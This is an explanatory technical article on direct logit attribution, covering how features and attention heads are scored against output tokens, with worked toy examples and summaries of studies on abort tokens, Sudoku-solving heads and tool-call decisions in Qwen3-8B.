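# Direct logit attribution from a feature to an output token, and whether a represented state drives action

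## How a feature is scored against an output token

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is an interpretability method that calculates how much one internal component of a language model directly raises or lowers the model's score for a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). It excludes any effect the component has by influencing later parts of the network.

A language model with access to tools runs a search or edits a file by producing text. It emits either the token that opens a tool call or the first token of an ordinary reply. An action token is an output token that commits the model to an act, such as the one that opens a tool call. Researchers can often recover from a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that the task calls for a tool, that a plan has failed or that a patient is at risk, even though the output text shows no sign of it. For such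 a state to affect the action, there must be a readout, a computation that turns the state into a change in the action token's score. DLA measures the simplest possible readout, in which the state adds to the score directly with no layer in between.

### From the residual stream to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and DLA rests on a way of describing them that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model first turns each input token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers follows, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), a large bank of simple units or neurons, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual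 stream, and neither overwrites what is already there. At the end of the network the stream $h$ is therefore a plain sum of the embedding $e$ and everything the attention and MLP parts wrote along the way:

$$h = e + \sum_{\ell} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

The residual stream does no processing. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the independent units that make up an attention layer) remove information this way. They also found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A transformer therefore has plenty of room for information that lines up with no output token.

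The output stage begins with a final normalisation, which divides $h$ by a measure of its own size, the scale $s$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. (Layer normalisation, the older variety, also subtracts the average of the coordinates and adds a constant.) Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $u_v$, and the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream is the token's logit, its raw score:

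$$z_v = u_v \cdot \frac{g \odot h}{s}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For any two tokens the total cancels, which leaves a simple rule for the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

The model predicts each next token only from the residual stream at the current position. Information at an earlier position can affect the prediction only after attention moves it to the current position.

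### Features, dictionaries and probes

Single neurons are a poor unit to score because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. A feature in this sense is a direction in the model's activations that is active when some recognisable condition holds.

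The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on activations saved from the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty keeps the activations sparse. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

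The SAE's training doesn't use the model's subsequent output. Bricken and colleagues note that the features could therefore, in theory, reflect structure in the text alone and have no relevance to how the network works. The features' effects on the output are a fair test of them because the SAE wasn't trained on those effects.

The scoring method depends on which part of the model the SAE is trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) covers dictionaries for the residual stream, MLP layers and attention layers. A decoder direction from a residual-stream SAE is already a vector in the stream. One from an SAE on the neurons inside an MLP layer, as in *Towards Monosemanticity*, must first be multiplied by that layer's output weights. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so its decoder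 directions describe what the layer adds to the stream. Transcoder features from different layers describe separate additions, so their direct scores can be summed. A residual-stream SAE describes everything that has accumulated so far, so the same vector can appear in the dictionaries of many layers, and summing its scores would count it several times.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature switches on, and the decoder vector determines what it adds when active. Either vector can be easy to interpret when the other is not. A label such as "the plan has failed" usually comes from looking at the texts where a feature is active, which is evidence about the encoder. The direct score uses the decoder vector, and the encoder affects it only through the size of the activation.

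Many of the studies below also use probes. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum and a threshold, that researchers train to recover a piece of information from activations. If a probe works, the activations contain that information in a form simple enough for the classifier to detect. Training chooses the weight vector that best separates the labelled examples, which may not be a direction the model writes along or reads from.

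### The direct score

Suppose a feature has activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$ at the position where the model is about to produce its next token. It accounts for a vector $f d$ in the residual stream, and the stream is $fd$ plus everything else. Normalisation is the only obstacle to splitting the logit in the same way. Elhage and colleagues deal with it by noticing that every step of layer normalisation apart from the division by the scale is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so it can go into the neighbouring weights once and for all. The scale does depend on the prompt, but it is a single number. Measure it on the actual run, hold it fixed, and the whole path from stream to logit is linear. The feature's share of the logit of token $v$ is then

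$$\text{DLA}(v) = \frac{f}{s}\; d \cdot \tilde{u}_v, \qquad \tilde{u}_v = g \odot u_v$$

or in words, the activation times the dot product of the decoder direction with the token's unembedding vector (gain included), divided by the scale. This is the direct score. The same sum works for an attention head or a whole layer, with its output vector in place of $fd$.

The formula makes three assumptions:

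1. The scale stays where it is, although the feature itself contributes to the length of the stream.
2. The feature's vector counts in full even if a later layer cancels it. In that case the later layer gets a negative score of its own, and only the sum of the two reveals that nothing reached the output.
3. The dictionary describes the stream correctly. SAEs and transcoders always leave some error, so the scores of all the features do not quite add up to the logit, and the missing part may be the one that matters.

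A score for one token is hard to interpret by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. A feature that raises the action token by 2.5 logits and every other token by 2.5 as well has done nothing. Bricken and colleagues handle this by shifting each feature's scores so that the median over the vocabulary is zero. When there is a definite alternative it is better to score the difference between two tokens,

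$$\text{DLA}(A) - \text{DLA}(B) = \frac{f}{s}\; d \cdot (\tilde{u}_A - \tilde{u}_B)$$

because any common shift cancels and the result translates directly into odds. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, use such differences to break a model's preferences into parts. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the small model Qwen3.5-2B puts "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect", and the largest contributions to that gap come from directions to do with software defects. (Their directions come from a dictionary of the unembedding vectors, not of activations, but the arithmetic of the difference is the same.) The price is that the answer depends on the alternative. A feature may favour a tool call over a plain answer while both lose to a clarifying question, and then the difference between the first two has no bearing on what the model does.

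The score can also be computed without a prompt, by leaving out the activation and projecting the feature's decoder direction through the normalisation and the unembedding. This gives a list of the tokens that the feature would promote if it were active. Liu and Deng compute it this way, applying the final normalisation to the decoder vector by itself instead of using the scale of a real residual stream, a choice they flag as open to question. If the model's normalisation only rescales, this choice multiplies all of a single feature's scores by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens stays the same, but the scores are no longer logits on any actual prompt.

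The weights-only list can also make a feature look more important than it is. Bricken and colleagues, who call the list's entries logit weights, give three possible reasons. The weights may be so small that they barely move the output even after multiplication by a typical activation. The feature may be active only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. Or the linear treatment of the normalisation may be a bad approximation. Multiplying by the activation on a given prompt solves the problem of small weights but doesn't account for the other features, since a direct score of 2 logits is the same whether the rival token leads by 1 or by 15. To judge whether a state drives an action, the relevant comparison is between the score multiplied by the activation and the gap left by the rest of the model.

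### A worked example

In a toy model, the residual stream has three coordinates. A feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has activation 5, the scale is 2 and every gain is 1. The action token has the unembedding vector (1, 0.5, 0). The alternative, a text token that would begin an ordinary reply, has (0.2, 0.1, 1).

The feature adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) to the stream, which normalisation scales to (1.5, 2, 0). The dot product is 1.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 logits for the action token and 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 logits for the text token. The direct score on the difference is 2 logits, so the feature multiplies the odds of acting by $e^2$, about 7.4.

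That sounds decisive, and it need not be. Say everything else in the model favours text by 3 logits:

| Activation of the feature | Action logit minus text logit | Odds of action to text | Two-way probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| 5 | −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 10 | +1 | 2.7 | 73% |

The two-way probability ignores all other tokens, and the table keeps the scale at 2 throughout. At activation 5, the feature has made the action several times more likely, but a model that always emits its top-scoring token still writes text. Doubling the activation to 10 doubles the direct score and squares the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds, bringing it to about 55. In this example, that is enough for the model to take the action instead.

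The fixed scale is an idealisation even in this small case. If deleting the feature raised the scale from 2 to 2.5, the lead that everything else gives the text token would shrink from 3 logits to 2.4. The action token's logit minus the text token's would then go from −1 to −2.4, a drop of 1.4 rather than the 2 that the direct score gives.

A second feature has a decoder direction along (1, −2, 0). Its dot product with the action token's vector is 1 − 1 = 0, and with the text token's vector it is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The feature therefore scores zero on both tokens, and on their difference, however strongly it is active. It may still determine which token the model outputs if a later layer responds to it.

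Unlike the toy, some real models pass their logits through a softcap, a curve that flattens large values. With a cap of the form $30\tanh(z/30)$, a feature that raises a logit from 0 to 2.5 keeps almost all of its effect, while one that raises a logit from 20 to 22.5 changes the final value by only about 1.6. The cap preserves the order of the tokens, but a feature's direct score no longer equals the change in the final logit. He and colleagues excluded the two Gemma-4 models from their comparison of methods for this reason.

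Other architectures apply an extra normalisation to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. If a transcoder imitates the output before this normalisation, its decoder directions must be multiplied by the normalisation's gains and divided by the scale of the layer's whole output to match what the stream receives. Omitting this correction can give the score the wrong sign. In the toy model, a direction (1, −1, 0) favours the action token over text, since its dot product with the difference (0.8, 0.4, −1) is 0.4. If the extra normalisation triples the middle coordinate, the direction becomes (1, −3, 0) and the product is −0.4.

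### Where the method came from

The idea of applying the output stage to states other than the final one goes back to the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) described in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The post decoded GPT-2's residual stream after each of its 48 layers as if it were the final state. The decoded guesses started as nonsense or shallow associations and moved closer to the model's final prediction from layer to layer, often getting near it well before the last layer. There were exceptions, such as a sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", where the model identified "plasma" as the next word only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist also warned that the activations presumably hold other information that decoding them into output tokens would not reveal.

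*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) later reported that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes part of the difficulty to drift, a model's tendency to represent the same thing differently at different depths. Drift also limits direct scores. The formula still gives an early feature's direct contribution exactly, but if later layers translate the feature's content into another direction before the output is computed, the original vector's contribution may be irrelevant.

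Elhage and colleagues focused on the components that write to the stream rather than on the stream itself. They argued that because the stream is a sum, it is more natural to multiply out the weights and find how each component connects to the logits. They did this for attention-only models of up to two layers. The shortest path, from a token's embedding straight to the unembedding, can only carry statistics about adjacent tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For attention heads, they computed how a head's output affects the next token's logits, which is DLA, though they did not call it that. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to both that work and a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, which traced the circuit of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence.

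Bricken and colleagues then applied the calculation to dictionary features, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Most of the feature's logit weights cluster around zero, while a small separate group of much higher weights belongs to Arabic characters and the fragments that encode them. To test the weights, the team ran the model on real text, subtracted the feature at every position and let the rest of the computation proceed. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and the prediction of a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts, got better. They also set the feature to its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and judged that the generated text fit their interpretation of the feature.

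Agreement between the logit weights and the intervention was close to guaranteed here, provided the dictionary was reasonably good. The model has one layer, and the features sit in its MLP, so only the output stage comes after them. A feature in layer 20 of a 60-layer model can also affect the output through the forty later layers, and its logit weights do not include those effects.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

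Changing a feature in the middle of such a model changes the final stream both through the feature's own vector and through the outputs of later layers that respond to it. The direct score covers the feature's own vector. The indirect effect is the change in the logit that comes through the later layers. The total effect is the change in the output when the feature changes and the rest of the model runs again. If the final scale stays the same, the total effect is exactly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, because the final stream is a sum. Any change in the scale also contributes to the total effect.

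The second feature of the worked example has a direct score of zero but can still affect the logits indirectly. Suppose it has unit length and activation 5, and a neuron in a later layer adds one unit along (0.6, 0.8, 0) for each unit of the feature's activation. The neuron then adds (3, 4, 0), and the action token gains 2 logits on the text token, so the feature's indirect effect is 2 logits. A table of direct scores would credit those 2 logits to the neuron. DLA always credits the component that wrote last, which is sometimes informative, but sometimes that component only passes on a decision made earlier.

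For small changes there is a formula that contains both parts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the effect of adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a decoder direction to the stream at some layer as

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\, J(h)\, d$$

where $J(h)$ is the table of sensitivities of every logit to every coordinate of the stream at that layer. Duan offers this as motivation for a set of experiments and not as a result, but it is a convenient way to see what DLA leaves out. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, $J$ includes one term for the route on which $d$ passes every later layer untouched. With the final scale fixed, that term times $d$ is the direct score per unit of activation. Every other term goes through at least one later attention or MLP layer. Those terms also depend on the prompt in a way the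 first does not, since later layers respond differently in different contexts.

Indirect effects are not rare, and the best-known circuit in Elhage and colleagues' small models depends on one. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. This works only because a head in the layer below has already recorded at each position which token came before it. The lower head determines where the induction head attends, so scoring the lower head's output directly against the copied token would miss its role. Liu and Deng make the corresponding point that an SAE feature can have a precise role in directing attention without matching a recognisable token on either its input or its output side. In the extreme case, a feature active only at earlier positions has no direct score for the next token, whatever its decoder direction, because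 attention must first carry its content forward.

Measuring a total effect requires an intervention, and there are three standard kinds. The first is ablation, which for an SAE feature usually means setting its activation to zero. This subtracts $fd$ from the stream once, and the later layers then run on the result. If the action disappears, the feature was necessary on that prompt. If nothing changes, the feature may still have contributed, because later components sometimes compensate for its removal.

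Patching replaces an activation with the one from another run, such as a run on a nearly identical prompt where no tool is needed. It tests whether that activation carries the difference between the two cases. Elhage and colleagues used a version of it to separate short paths from long ones. They saved the attention patterns from a normal run and forced them on later runs. In the first of these, they saved each head's output but kept it out of the residual stream, so only the embedding reached the unembedding. In each run after that, they replaced the heads' outputs with those saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one more head. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads in succession added little. They expected that larger models might differ, and they pointed out that because the attention patterns are frozen, the test doesn't measure how heads affect the attention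 of other heads.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream to test whether the state is enough to cause the action at the strength applied. Duan adds one unit of the feature's decoder direction at the last position and compares the logits with and without it. Duan avoids setting the feature to a constant value everywhere because that can lower the feature where it is strongly active and raise it elsewhere, mixing two opposite interventions in one experiment. Large additions can push the stream outside the range the model normally works in, and a change in behaviour then shows how the model handles an abnormal input but little about what the state does in ordinary use.

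People often use DLA to choose where to intervene, but a successful intervention does not prove that the effect took the direct path. Zeng and colleagues studied prompts in which a system instruction conflicts with a user instruction, for example when one asks for an answer in English and the other for an answer in French. They used the direct scores for the first output token to pick out attention heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. They then strengthened the system's part and weakened the user's part inside those heads. On one version of the test, the share of answers from Llama-3.1-8B that obeyed the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5%. The scores therefore identified heads that affect whether the model obeys the system instruction. But the outputs of the edited heads also feed every later layer, so the improvement is a total effect, and the accuracy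 figures do not show how much of it came by the direct path.

### Three questions about an internal state

For any state that might drive an action, then, there are three things to find out, and each has its own kind of evidence.

- Is the state represented? A probe that recovers it, or a feature that is reliably active when the condition holds, is evidence that it is.
- Is it written directly to the action token? The direct score answers this, on the difference between the action token and the token the model would otherwise produce.
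- Does changing it change the action? Only ablation, patching or steering can show that.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to another. A probe can recover information from a direction that no later layer responds to. A feature with a direct score of zero can still control the action through a later neuron, as in the toy model. A feature with a large positive score can fail to change the action because the rest of the model favors a different one by a larger margin. A feature with a negative score may lower the action token's logit directly but raise it by more through later layers.

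Whether a feature changes the action also depends on which outcome is measured. When the first toy feature has an activation of 5, the probability of a tool call is 27%, and ablating the feature lowers it to 4.7%. Over many samples, tool calls therefore fall by more than four-fifths. But if we always take the top-scoring token, the model produces ordinary text both before and after the ablation, so the feature seems to have no effect on behaviour.

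## Small transformers that abort a plan or fill a grid

In a one-layer transformer, only the MLP comes between the attention heads and the output stage, so researchers can account for nearly all of an action token's logit and check each part by intervention. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a token that means "abandon this attempt".

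### The abort task

The task is path-finding in a graph, which *ALPINE* (2024) used as an abstract version of planning. The graph has numbered nodes and one-way edges, and the prompt gives only a start node and a target. The model has to write a path one node at a time, using edges it learned from example paths.

Feng and colleagues added a second kind of training text, with a valid partial path, one step along an edge that doesn't exist, and then the abort token. The training loss covered only the abort token, so the model learned to flag bad steps without learning to produce them. When the trained model emits the token, an external program discards the attempt and starts again from the prompt.

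The internal analysis used six models, each trained on its own graph of 300 nodes. Each has one layer, two attention heads and about 1.9 million parameters. After a bad step was injected into held-out paths, the models gave the abort token an average probability of 99.7%.

To detect a bad step, a model must relate the current node to the previous one. Adding up separate evidence about each node isn't enough. Suppose the graph has edges from A to B and from C to D, but none from A to D or from C to B. If the score for a step were a number for the previous node plus a number for the current node, the scores of the two real edges would add up to the same total as those of the two missing ones, so no threshold could separate them.

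Feng and colleagues built a transformer by hand to show how one layer can solve this. One attention head fetches the list of nodes that the previous node $p$ leads to. The MLP has a unit for each node $v$, which computes

$$\max(0,\; \mathbf{1}[i=v] + A_{pv} - 1)$$

where $i$ is the current node, $\mathbf{1}[i=v]$ is 1 if $v$ is the current node and 0 otherwise, and $A_{pv}$ is 1 if there is an edge from $p$ to $v$. The unit is active only when both terms are 1, meaning that the last step followed a real edge. An active unit pushes the abort logit down, and if none is active the abort token wins.

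### What the abort decision depends on

The trained models might have found some other solution, so the team intervened on them just after a bad step. The results below exclude the 82% of paths where the current node cannot reach the target, because an unreachable target is another reason to abort. On those paths, the model still aborted with probability 0.72 after the team repaired the bad step.

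| Intervention after a bad step | Probability of aborting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Remove attention to the current node, both heads | 0.997 |
| Remove attention to the target, both heads | 0.911 |
| Remove attention to the previous node, main head | 0.089 |
| Remove attention to the previous node, both heads | 0.008 |
| Swap the previous node so that the last step is valid | 0.001 |
| Remove the MLP's output | 0.000 |

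The main head is the one that attends more to the previous node after a bad step. The swap is the most convincing test because it changes only one input token and lets the network run normally. Deleting the output of the model's only MLP is much cruder and could disrupt almost anything the model does.

### Splitting the abort logit

With the normalisation scale taken from the actual run, the abort logit is exactly the sum of a part from the residual stream before the MLP and a part from the MLP's output. Feng and colleagues also split the abort margin, the abort logit minus the highest node logit, in this way. The margin totals below are the sums of the two parts.

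| Quantity | Before the MLP | From the MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort logit, bad step | −0.68 | +29.6 | 29.0 |
| Abort logit, previous node swapped | −1.15 | +1.5 | 0.3 |
| Abort margin, bad step | −1.0 | +22.4 | +21.4 |
| Abort margin, previous node swapped | −1.7 | −10.2 | −11.9 |

The swap lowers the abort logit by 28.7, and about 28 of that comes from the MLP. The contribution from before the MLP hardly changes, and it is slightly negative even when the model is almost certain to abort.

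Attention contributes to aborting, though the direct scores alone might suggest it doesn't. The abort response disappears when the heads can't attend to the previous node. At the final position, the swap changes only the attention output before the MLP, so whatever the MLP uses to tell a bad step from a valid one must already be in the stream it receives. The attention output has a large indirect effect and almost no direct one, like the feature in the toy model that scored zero and acted through a later neuron.

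The abort logit alone doesn't show whether the MLP favours aborting; the margin between that logit and the best next node's logit is also needed. On ordinary valid paths, the MLP adds 4.0 to the abort logit on average, but it raises the best next node's logit by more. Its contribution to the margin is therefore −8.1, which favours continuing over aborting.

The signal within the MLP is fairly concentrated, with the ten largest units supplying between 63% and 87% of the MLP's contribution after a bad step. In the trained models, units raise the abort logit after a bad step, whereas the hand-built units lower it after a valid one.

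### Present, but not in a form the output reads

The unembedding can only add up contributions from different parts of the stream. If the attention weights were fixed, the stream before the MLP would add one amount to the abort token's logit for the previous node and another for the current node, which is the additive score that doesn't work.

The trained models' attention weights vary, though. The main head gives the previous node 58% of its attention after a bad step and 17% after a valid one, so the attention layer may already do some of the comparison between the two nodes. If so, the result lies along directions that barely affect the abort logit until the MLP processes them.

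Feng and colleagues also fitted a purely additive model to the training labels of one graph, with separate terms for the previous node, the current node and the target. This model gave the abort token a probability of 56.6% after bad steps and about 8% after valid steps, compared with 99.99% and 0.01% for the trained transformer.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a limited observer can compute. In standard information theory, by contrast, an encrypted message carries a great deal of information about the sender's plans, even if nobody who intercepts it can decrypt it. Under the paper's definition, computation can create usable information, as the MLP does for the unembedding.

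An older example shows the same division of labour in a task with known mathematics. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113. The embeddings represent each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $w$. The attention and MLP layers combine these into

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

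together with the matching sine, and the output weights read the answer off those. The products are the part that addition can't supply. Almost nothing useful reaches the logits by going around the MLP, although the stream before it contains both numbers.

Information is sometimes unreadable only because it is in the wrong coordinates. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of stopping a model's computation early, applied the final unembedding directly to the stream at an intermediate layer and found an acceptance rate between 0.003 and 0.014. The study attributes this to mismatched coordinates, which a matrix can correct, but no matrix can fix the abort case if the model has not yet combined the two nodes.

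A model can also represent information without using it, at least on the route a researcher is testing. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, given the digit's position $D$. At the token for $D$, linear probes recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly, which suggested that the model calculates the quotient there and sends it to the output. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with values from other prompts. When the other prompt had a different $N$ or $B$, every answer stayed the same. When it had a different $D$, 99.84% of the answers changed to fit the new $D$. The output positions were therefore using $D$ from that token, but not the quotient. In the abort models, by contrast, the swap shows that the model does use the previous node's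 identity.

### Attention heads that write straight to the logits

Attention output is sometimes readable without a later layer. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked Sudoku solutions. Its vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell. The model solved 97.5% of held-out puzzles.

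In the middle layers, linear probes classified perfectly whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, but probes for which digit occupied a given cell were only about 80% accurate. To check that the model uses the row, column and box information, the researchers edited the residual stream to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in all three. At layer 4, this edit lowered the logit of that placement by about 25 and changed the top prediction in over 99% of cases.

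Several attention heads each specialise in one region of the grid. Kniazev and Fijalkow computed the direct scores of a head that attends to the middle three columns. If a digit is already in one of those columns, the head lowers that digit's logit in every cell of the column and slightly raises it in the other two. If the digit is missing from a column, the head raises its logit there. Heads for rows and boxes follow the same pattern, so heads in the middle of the network apply the rule against repeating a digit directly to the logits.

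The arrangement of the unembedding vectors probably helps. Placement tokens that share a digit and a row have similar vectors, and unrelated tokens have nearly perpendicular ones, so a head can shift the logits for a digit across a whole row by writing in one direction.

To test the heads causally, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced each head's output with its average over other puzzles and measured what happened to illegal placements:

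| Head | Region | Change in illegal logits, own region | Change in a comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |

These are total effects, and the study doesn't isolate the direct effect. The ablations do confirm the sign and location of the head's effect, since illegal placements became more plausible in the region where the head had been suppressing them.

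The last MLP contains 91 neurons that each become active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Their output weights raise all nine placement tokens for that cell by 3.00 logits on average, with almost no difference between the digits. The direct score for one digit over another in the same cell is therefore close to zero. Each neuron makes the model fill its cell now instead of another one, but has little influence on which digit goes there. The correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.77% of cases before the MLP runs.

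On boards with two such cells, ablating the neuron for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The 11.4 is larger than the 3.00 at least partly because the 3.00 is calculated from the weights alone and leaves out how active the neuron is. No layer follows this MLP, so the whole 11.4 is a direct effect, apart from any change in the normalisation scale.

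### From components to features and larger models

Both studies score whole components or single neurons, not dictionary features. The same arithmetic applies to features, but a component with a total near zero may contain features with large scores of opposite sign. So the −0.68 from before the MLP in the abort models doesn't show that every feature there would score close to zero.

A feature's direct score also depends on whether it is taken from before or after the conversion. A feature for the identity of the previous node, taken from the attention output, could be essential to aborting and still have a negligible direct score, while a feature for "the last step was invalid", taken from the MLP's output, should have a large one.

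*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the middle layers of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, contain features that represent the board, such as an opponent's piece on a given square. Features in a later MLP layer indicate that a particular move is legal and contribute directly to that move's logit.

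It is less clear how well the clean split in the abort models would hold in a large language model. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained language model, to emit an abort token while planning how to stack blocks. With retries, the share of valid plans rose from 70.4% to 93.3%, though a baseline trained for equally long closed most of that gap. They measured only this model's behaviour and did not decompose its abort logit.

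In deeper models, a state may also be easiest to detect many layers before it affects the output. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how one language model represents its conversation partner's expertise. Probe accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to near chance before the middle of the network, and the model represented the partner's expertise well before it affected the output.

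*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a nearly exact accounting in models with three to four billion parameters. The prompts contain sentences labelled with arbitrary words, and the model has to label a new sentence. Certain attention heads, which the paper calls readers, collect the label from examples that match the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers made a second prompt by replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class while keeping its label. Patching the outputs of twenty readers from that prompt into the original run reproduced about 60% of the altered prompt's effect on the answer.

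Holding the inputs to the last six layers at their original values left only about a third of the readers' effect. The rest depended on later attention heads and MLPs, and no single head contributed more than 0.2 logits directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, doing the same removed none of the readers' effect. Direct scores would therefore miss most of what these heads do in the first model but could capture much more of it in Llama-3.2-3B, although the heads have the same role in both.

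## The decision to call a tool in Qwen3-8B

When Qwen3-8B answers without first writing out its reasoning, every tool call starts with the same special token, the call token. Any other first token begins an ordinary reply. The decision to call a tool therefore depends on whether the call token has the highest logit at the last position of the prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) traced that decision back through the model's 36 layers using direct scores and interventions.

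### Prompts that differ in one verb

A tool prompt can be several hundred tokens long. It contains role instructions, a description of the available tools, a template for writing a call, and finally the user's request. Any of these could influence the decision to call a tool, so it is hard to know what to vary in an experiment.

Gong and colleagues found that changing one verb in a coding request was enough to change whether the model called a tool. Their prompts offer the model a tool for writing files and ask it to do something with a function. The model calls the tool when the request begins "Save the function body in solve.py", but writes text when "Explore" replaces "Save". They used five execution verbs (add, build, complete, save, write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which the verb changed the model's first token,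 using 300 for the analysis and 200 for testing.

The effect of a verb depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call on 4% of prompts when the tool wrote files and on 100% when the tool submitted reviews. The model seems to respond to whether the request matches something the tool can do.

### Finding the decision and changing it

To locate the decision, the team patched the residual stream of each analysis prompt with the stream from the matching execution prompt, one layer and one position at a time. Patching had an effect at the verb in earlier layers and at the last token of the prompt in later ones. Patching the last token at the input to layer 24 (counting from zero) produced a tool call on every held-out analysis prompt.

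They then subtracted the analysis stream from the execution stream at that point in each of the 300 pairs and averaged the results:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_i \left(h_i^{\text{exec}} - h_i^{\text{analysis}}\right)$$

This average is the tool-call vector. To test it, the vector was added to the residual stream on held-out analysis prompts and subtracted on held-out execution prompts.

| Intervention at layer 24 | Calls before | Calls after | Call logit before | Call logit after |
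|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to analysis prompts | 0% | 100% | 25.11 | 32.50 |
| Subtract from execution prompts | 100% | 0% | 32.28 | 24.80 |

In a separate control with vectors fitted at layers 22 to 25, layer 24 was the earliest where both interventions worked completely. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect at layers 23 and 25, but at layer 24 it induced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts. A large enough vector can therefore change some decisions even when its direction is arbitrary.

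The vector came from short coding prompts with a single request, but it also worked for web search, database queries and email once Gong and colleagues adjusted its length using examples from each new domain. It then induced and suppressed tool calls on 100% of test prompts.

A harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 available tools. At its original length, the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made and induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where it would have written text. A random vector suppressed 1.5% of the calls and induced calls on 0.0% of the text turns.

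Adding the vector in these conversations raised the call logit by 19.42 on average, compared with 7.39 on coding prompts, but 30% of the turns still began with text. On those turns, either the text token must have had a very large lead or the intervention must have raised its logit too. The call logit alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Scoring features against the vector

To explain how the vector forms, Gong and colleagues began with the parts of the prompt that stay the same within a pair. They removed some of these parts and measured the average probability of a tool call, using analysis verbs and neutral verbs such as "handle" and "consider".

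| Fixed parts of the prompt | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and call template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role and call template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Call template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The call template makes the model tend to call a tool, and the tool description makes it sensitive to the wording of the request. The researchers describe this tendency as a default that analysis verbs override. But the default depends on the request, since greetings and unrelated questions never triggered a call, and a coding task with no verb triggered one only 32.3% of the time.

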